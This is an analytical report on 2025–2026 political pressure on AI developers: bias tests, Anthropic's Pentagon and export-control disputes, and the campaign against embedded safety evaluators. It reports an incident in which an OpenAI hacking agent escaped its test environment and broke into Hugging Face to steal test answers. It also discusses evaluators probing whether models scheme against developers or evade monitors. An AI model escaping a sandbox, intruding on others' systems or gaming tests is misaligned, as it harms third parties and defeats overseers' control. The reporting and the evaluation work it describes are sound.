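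Anthropic published its own test in November. It gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides of a question and measured how often the two replies were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude models scored 94% and 95%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

These results call for some caution, because each company designed the test its own models did well on, and Anthropic used a Claude model as the main grader. Neither test can establish what a fair answer is. Trump's order requires both balance and truth, but a model that gives both sides equal space on whether vaccines cause autism would score well for balance and badly for truth.

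Political pressure probably affected when Anthropic published its bias test more than how it trained Claude. The company says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before Trump returned to office. But it published the test less than four months after Trump's order, and three weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly answered claims that Claude was unusually biased. OpenAI's case is similar. Developers that expect federal buyers to ask for bias scores have an obvious reason to produce them.

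Pressure explains more of what happened at Meta, although it came from a private lawsuit. Robby Starbuck, the activist who had accused the Election Integrity Partnership of putting him on an enemies list, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the Capitol attack. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. His complaint about a damaging falsehood was legitimate, but Meta could have corrected the error and compensated him. Giving him a say over political bias in general was a larger concession. Meta was already moving in this direction, however. When it released Llama 4 that April, it said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that its new model refused fewer than 2% of questions on disputed subjects, down from 7%.

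Independent evidence from later in 2025 suggests outright refusals were no longer the main problem. In the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models to argue each side. No model refused. But when the researchers asked for a social media post answering "no" to a question, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote a post answering "yes" 22% of the time. Requests for a "yes" post failed less often, 11% of the time for OpenAI's model and 13% for DeepSeek's.

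Simple bias against conservatives doesn't explain the pattern. OpenAI's model, for instance, was restrictive about posts arguing against free speech, and DeepSeek's was restrictive about posts accusing China of destabilising the Middle East. Greene and Shapiro think the differences come from the companies' design choices, since the models were probably trained on similar data. If they are right, content policy staff have real influence over political argument, as Andreessen had said.

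### Whether any of this reached work on dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of these demands concerned political answers, and there is no sign that a developer dismissed anyone because of them. Bailey's third request could in theory have covered more than political answers, because some developers remove text about making weapons from their training data, and a lawyer could describe that as restricting an input to produce a curated response. But every example Bailey gave was about Trump or American history.

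The clearest case of a censorship charge against people who tested for dangerous capabilities involved the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under agreements with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff tested whether new models could do such things as hack computers or help with biological weapons. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security".

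Lutnick then gave the centre much the same work as before, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests of models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The administration wanted to drop the work on fairness and misinformation. In March, Wired had reported that the standards institute was asking its outside research partners to work on reducing "ideological bias" and had removed references to AI safety and fairness from their agreement. For a safety team at an AI company, the renaming changed little beyond the name of the office it dealt with, but it showed that an official could apply the word "censorship" to testing models for weapons risks and still let the tests continue.

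State officials did interfere with such testing in 2026, for almost the opposite reason. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and fourteen other Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The signatories included Catherine Hanaway, Bailey's successor in Missouri. In July OpenAI had been testing how well an AI agent could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agent escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

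The attorneys general accused OpenAI of doing too little about safety. They told it to protect employees who reported harm and to preserve its records of any warnings or recommendations about safeguards, which could help safety staff whose advice the company had ignored. But they also told OpenAI to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking in internal tests until it could show that it could control the models.

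Three weeks later, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the same incident. The company had already been told in the August letter to keep all material relating to any employee who was involved in the tests or knew about them. Hostile politicians may now read those employees' messages, as happened to Twitter's moderators, although this time the politicians are asking why the employees weren't stricter.

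## Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

In 2026 two federal departments acted against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In the Pentagon dispute, judges have disagreed in two rulings on whether officials punished Anthropic for its speech.

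### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe a good working relationship. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and Pentagon records show no supply chain concern about the company before the dispute.

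Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

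In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

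Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have barely restricted the military in practice, and the two sides were mainly arguing about who had the right to set them.

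### Hegseth's ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

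Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump posted that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would never dictate how the military fights. He called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people work on AI risk. He said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

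On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws that Congress had written to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported ties to Russia, and knew of no American company that the government had designated.

### The practical effects

Civilian agencies complied within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise one of the company's models. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if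 they stayed in force, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to file two cases, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation on 26 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The remaining designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.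 Other agencies and private customers could keep using Claude.

### How a court decides whether officials retaliated

The government may not punish people for protected speech, even by withdrawing a benefit it didn't owe them. *Umbehr* (1996) concerned a Kansas county that ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who often criticised the county board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, although the county could have ended the contract for almost any other reason.

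Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials responded in a way that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for their response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, judges also weigh its interest in running its own operations, which gives it more freedom than it has when it regulates the public. Lin thought this freedom didn't apply to a government-wide ban and a boycott, but she wrote that Anthropic would have won either way.

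The D.C. Circuit applied a similar test. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation was harmful enough to meet the test, but the courts disagreed about motive.

### Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. She relied partly on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and partly on a four-page memo by Michael that contained the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He said Anthropic's risk level had "escalated" during the negotiations, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

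Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't. A model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

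The law behind the first designation, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that a supplier does neither by openly insisting on a contract term. The law also requires an explanation to Congress of why milder measures wouldn't work, which Hegseth had not given. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for his boycott.

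In court, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not say yes or no. She called the government's position "quite extreme", according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That case fell under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the act to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does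 it." Anthropic's lack of a remote switch for turning Claude off made no difference, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would shape how each one behaved by training it.

In his passage on free speech, which Reason published, Katsas relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic had rejected the contract clause. Katsas acknowledged that Hegseth's post was full of insults but thought it was really about the rejected clause.

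| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott, first designation | Second designation |
| Supply chain law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Main evidence of motive | Officials' posts, Michael's memo, timing | Years of tolerated advocacy, then action after the refusal |
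| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Officials had to give it beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won |

### Why the judges disagreed

The two readings of supply chain law are compatible because Congress worded the two statutes differently. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute in her case. The findings on speech are harder to reconcile because both courts considered much the same events.

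Katsas's timeline shows that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's general campaigning. It is weaker evidence about the February criticism, because Amodei both refused the clause and issued a public rebuke in his statement of 26 February, and anything that followed could have been a response to either. Michael's memo is just as ambiguous, since he complained about both the contract terms and the press coverage. His friendly email is very hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur, but it also fits Katsas's view that the quarrel was about a clause, because the Pentagon was still ready to sign if it could get acceptable wording.

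The scale of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. Anthropic's refusal of a contract clause can explain why the Pentagon would want Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' products. It doesn't explain why the federal personnel office had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army couldn't use it to write advertisements. Only Lin reviewed those wider measures, and her finding of retaliation is most convincing there. The D.C. Circuit's explanation of the narrower designation is plausible, though Michael's complaints about the press make it hard to believe that speech played no part.

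### Whether a buyer must accept a supplier's limits

The Pentagon has a good argument that a buyer may refuse goods that come with conditions, and an army has better reasons to do so than most buyers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to return a call. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove the president and members of Congress, who decide what the military may lawfully do, but not Amodei.

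Some of the Pentagon's other evidence was weaker. The Pentagon noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic objected to the penalties that officials added, which went far beyond the loss of the Pentagon's business. It never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to drop Claude by ordinary means. The government answered that not buying Claude wouldn't remove it from other contractors' products. That is a fair point, but Michael didn't raise it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

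Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because Congress had listed it alongside words like "sabotage". Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

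AI safety teams routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the models won't do some of what a customer asks. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, officials could treat that training as manipulation even if the developer had disclosed it and meant well. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to ask its safety staff for a version of the model that refuses less.

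The ruling may not last. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.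 WIRED expected the litigation over both rulings to take years.

### The June export-control order

The second dispute was shorter. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. A model used over the internet will have foreign users, so such a restriction can take it off the market entirely. TechSpot attributes the shutdown to security concerns and says Anthropic and the administration reached an agreement before the end of June. The models returned on 1 July.

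The available evidence shows no political motive. The timing raises suspicion, because Trump had called Anthropic a radical left company less than four months earlier. But the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos in April, and the administration let both models return while it was still fighting Anthropic in court. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, even though it had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Officials would have had no reason to restrain Anthropic's rival if they were merely retaliating against Anthropic.

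Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. In a June executive order, Trump had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But a developer that has seen Commerce remove a competitor's models will find it risky to decline a voluntary review, and if it needs the government's approval to be confident of staying on the market, that approval is close to a licence.

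A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether officials treat a company they dislike the same way as one they favour. The system might still strengthen safety teams, since a developer would need their test results to persuade officials that a model was safe to release.

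### How these disputes differ from the platform cases

Trump's "woke" insult resembled earlier attacks on Twitter's moderators, but he and Hegseth were objecting to Anthropic's rule about what one customer could do with Claude. They didn't accuse the company's staff of censoring the public, and the court record contains no demand that it dismiss anyone. Anthropic based the rule partly on its testing of Claude, but Amodei defended it himself, so the pressure fell more on the company's leadership than on its safety researchers.

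The government also had more direct power over Anthropic than it had over the platforms. When Biden's aides pressed Facebook about vaccine posts, they could only hint at consequences such as changes to Section 230. But the government was a major customer of Anthropic, and Trump could order every agency to stop using Claude. The Commerce Department could also decide whether Anthropic's newest models stayed on sale. Lin cited *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court's ruling on official threats, in rejecting the claim that a contract dispute can't involve protected speech. However, officials who punish a supplier for its opinions can often also point to a real business disagreement, and such a disagreement was enough for the D.C. Circuit.

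Meta and YouTube paid to settle Trump's lawsuits and promised Jordan that they would resist future pressure from governments. Anthropic instead sued the government ten days after Trump's post. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they couldn't trace their injuries to particular officials. Anthropic avoided that problem because Trump and Hegseth had named the company and announced its punishment themselves. It also had more public support than trust and safety workers got from their own field in 2025. Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from the free-speech group FIRE, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities.

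By suing, Anthropic protected most of its business but not its military work. Lin's injunction took effect within a month of the ban, before the company suffered most of the losses it feared. The Pentagon kept removing Claude under the other designation, and said in the autumn that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

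## The September 2026 campaign against embedded AI safety evaluators

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind effective altruism. By September, officials and campaigners were making similar charges against the outside safety evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to let in. This time the opponents made the comparison themselves, calling the evaluators a new version of trust and safety.

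In an essay that month urging AI developers to slow down, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

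### What the evaluators asked for

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these testers often had little time and limited access and information. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that they need more than this. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and that a dangerous model might also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

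On 18 September more than a hundred people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The signatories wanted every frontier AI company to embed several evaluating organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. Evaluators would examine the company's models, training, safeguards and serious incidents. They would have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data, and could talk to staff one to one.

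An AI company could not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they found. Evaluators would publish their findings and could go directly to the company's board. The company could redact some material, such as trade secrets and security details, but only for a limited time.

The signatories also wanted evaluators who reached unflattering conclusions to keep their funding and be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. A company could still drop an evaluator for bad work or leaking secrets, but it might hesitate to drop one who had just criticised it, because the evaluator could call the dismissal retaliation.

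The letter's signatories wanted conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced", not just promised voluntarily. They did not ask for a power to block a release or to decide how a model answers questions.

### Sacks's argument

David Sacks had already spent a week arguing against new regulation. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted AI companies disciplined through product liability, meaning lawsuits by people a product has harmed, rather than through government approval. The next day he said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

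His post of 18 September linked to the forum's letter. Sacks argued roughly as follows:

1. During media-made panics over Russia and Covid-19, social media companies created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives and dissidents.
2. The alarm about AI is another media-made panic.
3. The evaluators would be "unfireable EA minders", loyal to effective altruism and beyond the companies' control.
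4. Whenever a company refused them something, they would tell the press that it was risking humanity, and the press would celebrate them as whistleblowers.
5. Therefore the evaluators would become a new trust and safety layer, and their censorship would be more comprehensive and harder to notice.

Trust and safety teams existed long before either panic, and journalists didn't invent the Hugging Face break-in. Sacks credits Elon Musk with exposing censorship through the Twitter Files, but the forum's letter cites posts by Musk and four other company leaders as calls for embedded evaluators.

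Sacks is more persuasive about the press. An evaluator with inside access and a right to publish would have leverage over a company that cares about its reputation, and no voter or shareholder would have chosen that evaluator. Some evaluators would probably be tempted to use this leverage to demand more than their findings justified.

But evaluators' leverage would amount to censorship only if they used it to change what models say about politics or other disputed subjects, and Sacks gives no evidence that they would.

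His alternative, liability, also has a gap. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a person suing an AI company would need to show what went wrong inside it. Evaluators' published reports would be some of the best evidence available, so liability would work better with evaluators.

### The Foundation for Freedom Online's article

Three days after the post, the Foundation for Freedom Online tried to fill in what Sacks had left out. It described a self-reinforcing system in which safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, charities subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It also argued that people who used to police online speech were moving into AI.

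The foundation's main example is Aviv Ovadya, an adviser on how to involve the public in technology policy. In 2021, after Facebook had suspended Trump, Ovadya suggested options to its Oversight Board between restoring his account and banning him, such as holding his posts for seven days and requiring experts to review them. Ovadya also suggested requiring people to watch instructional material and answer questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. Many people would find that patronising, and it is a fair example of experts coming between a politician and the public. But several of these options would have let Trump say more on Facebook than the suspension did, since it had silenced him there completely.

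In 2023 Ovadya joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The questions OpenAI proposed included how a chatbot should discuss public figures and disputed views. This work connects social media moderation to AI content policy, but the grants had nothing to do with testing whether a model can hack or deceive its developer.

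The other links are weaker:

| Link the foundation draws | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadya was a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created Hamilton 68, a dashboard of supposed Russian influence | He had ties to a group that worked on disinformation | That he worked on the dashboard |
| He wrote for the Journal of Democracy, which belongs to the federally funded National Endowment for Democracy | The endowment is interested in AI policy, and has published its own reports on it | That it influences any evaluator |
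| The chief executive of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has advocated open borders | One evaluator's leader holds views most conservatives reject | That those views affect METR's tests |
| METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government | METR has an indirect tie to the government | That officials direct METR's work |

The RAND link is particularly odd evidence of a plot against conservatives, because Trump had been running the federal government for twenty months. One adviser to a grants programme is also weak evidence for a claim about a whole field. The foundation could be right that more people have made the same move, but it would need to show that they had let their views on speech influence how they evaluated dangerous behaviour.

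### The attack on effective altruism

Sacks's phrase "EA minders" resembled what administration officials were saying about effective altruism that month. In mid-September a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation.

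In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities, and effective altruism grew out of it. Many members later concluded that advanced AI might kill everyone and began working to prevent that. In a 2024 survey by a forum for the movement, 70% of members placed themselves on the left. Like the political donations of Twitter's staff, this makes bias easy to suspect but doesn't prove it.

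Evaluators who all shared one outlook might agree too quickly about which dangers are serious and miss others. The forum's signatories seemed aware of this problem, since they asked companies to include differing viewpoints and to let evaluators publish their disagreements. The signatories were also more varied than Sacks suggested. They included a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has often criticised predictions of catastrophe, as well as people well known for fearing AI, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

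Forlini contrasts the officials' campaign with a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll suggests that the officials were attacking a small movement for a fear that most of the public shares. Fact-checkers lacked such broad public support when Meta dropped them, because most Republicans already thought they were biased. Forlini also says that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began, but the poll doesn't show that the attacks backfired, because executives were giving loud warnings in the same weeks and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention.

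### Whether evaluators would judge speech

The published plans for embedded evaluation mostly concern what AI systems do inside the companies that develop them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Oxford-founded research group GovAI, recommended starting with three subjects: how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the developer's models are aligned.

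The word "alignment" is ambiguous. Marc Andreessen asked in 2023 whose values an aligned model would follow, and a person could use the word to mean making a chatbot progressive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses it more narrowly. Apollo wants to find out whether models scheme, which means covertly working against their developers to pursue goals nobody intended. Conservative developers have as much reason as liberal ones to want to know this.

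The assignments that OpenAI agreed with evaluators in November are similar, and they don't require an opinion on abortion or vaccines. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and for failures that the company's own monitors missed.

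Still, evaluators sometimes have to judge speech. The forum's signatories wrote about "AI risks" without limiting which ones, and they gave a mental health evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation, as one early use of the forum's technical standard. To test whether a chatbot treats a suicidal user well, testers have to judge what it should say. Few people would call that political censorship, but the same method could be used on election rumours, and an evaluator with a broad mandate might decide that misinformation is a risk too.

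Sacks and the foundation would therefore have had a good case for a narrower demand: that companies list in each contract the dangers an evaluator may assess, exclude lawful political opinion, and publish the contract. That would address most of the censorship worry without keeping anyone out, and it would make subtle influence easier to notice.

### Who pays the evaluators

The complaint about money is stronger and doesn't depend on any claim about censorship. On 14 September Kevin Bass (2026) posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. He described Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as the overwhelming funder of METR's whole network. He wrote that the foundation's Anthropic shares had risen from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. If Anthropic failed,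 many of METR's funders would have much less to give.

Bass went too far when he described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll". By his own account, the money starts as gains in share value and reaches evaluators as grants from charities. But a person can have a conflict of interest without being on a payroll. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a similar dependence at Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public.

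Joe Bak-Coleman makes the most careful version of this argument. He once studied online misinformation at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, so he is hardly an ally of the campaigners. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how donors invest in AI companies and fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a forum member, had worked for OpenAI and then for a charity in the effective altruism movement.

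Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all of its staff's conflicts of interest would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks many would, and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the companies' inspectors. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

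*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also finds gaps in the forum's independence standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a large salary with the company while writing the report. The standard can't stop a company from rewarding a favorable report with another invitation. The forum could close the employment gap with a waiting period, but evaluators' hope of being invited back is harder to remove.

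None of these conflicts shows that an evaluator has changed a finding. Bass's argument about money implies that METR would go easy on Anthropic, while Sacks expects evaluators to bully the companies. Bass reconciles the two by saying that METR's network profits from both Anthropic's growth and public fear of AI. That is possible, and one could test it by checking whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than Anthropic's rivals.

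The two sets of critics disagree most about whether evaluators should be protected from dismissal. Sacks objects that companies couldn't fire the evaluators. Gyges, who wants stronger oversight, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Evaluators have a reason to please a company that can drop them, but, as Sacks says, they are unaccountable if nobody can. Banking deals with this by using inspectors who work for the government, which ultimately answers to voters.

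Government inspectors would bring political risks of their own. Officials recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That arrangement makes the centre's results harder to trust if the White House dislikes a company or is close to one. Independent evaluators with pooled funding look like the best compromise. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and none would choose who gets the money. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, but for now it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it.

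Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest might not have good enough tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the state of the science as well as about independence. A weak test from a trusted evaluator could convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

### What had followed by December 2026

The campaign seems to have produced no law, subpoena or lawsuit against the evaluators by early December, and Congress doesn't seem to have opened the investigation Bass wanted. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify to the Senate on 30 September, but as an expert witness on attacks by AI agents, invited by a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. By contrast, Yoel Roth had appeared before a Republican chairman in 2023 under subpoena. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026)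 says that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

METR did not lose work either. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

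The OpenAI agreements are much more limited than the permanent, unfireable layer that Sacks described. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's pledge. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which raises doubts about Goodfire's independence as an assessor.

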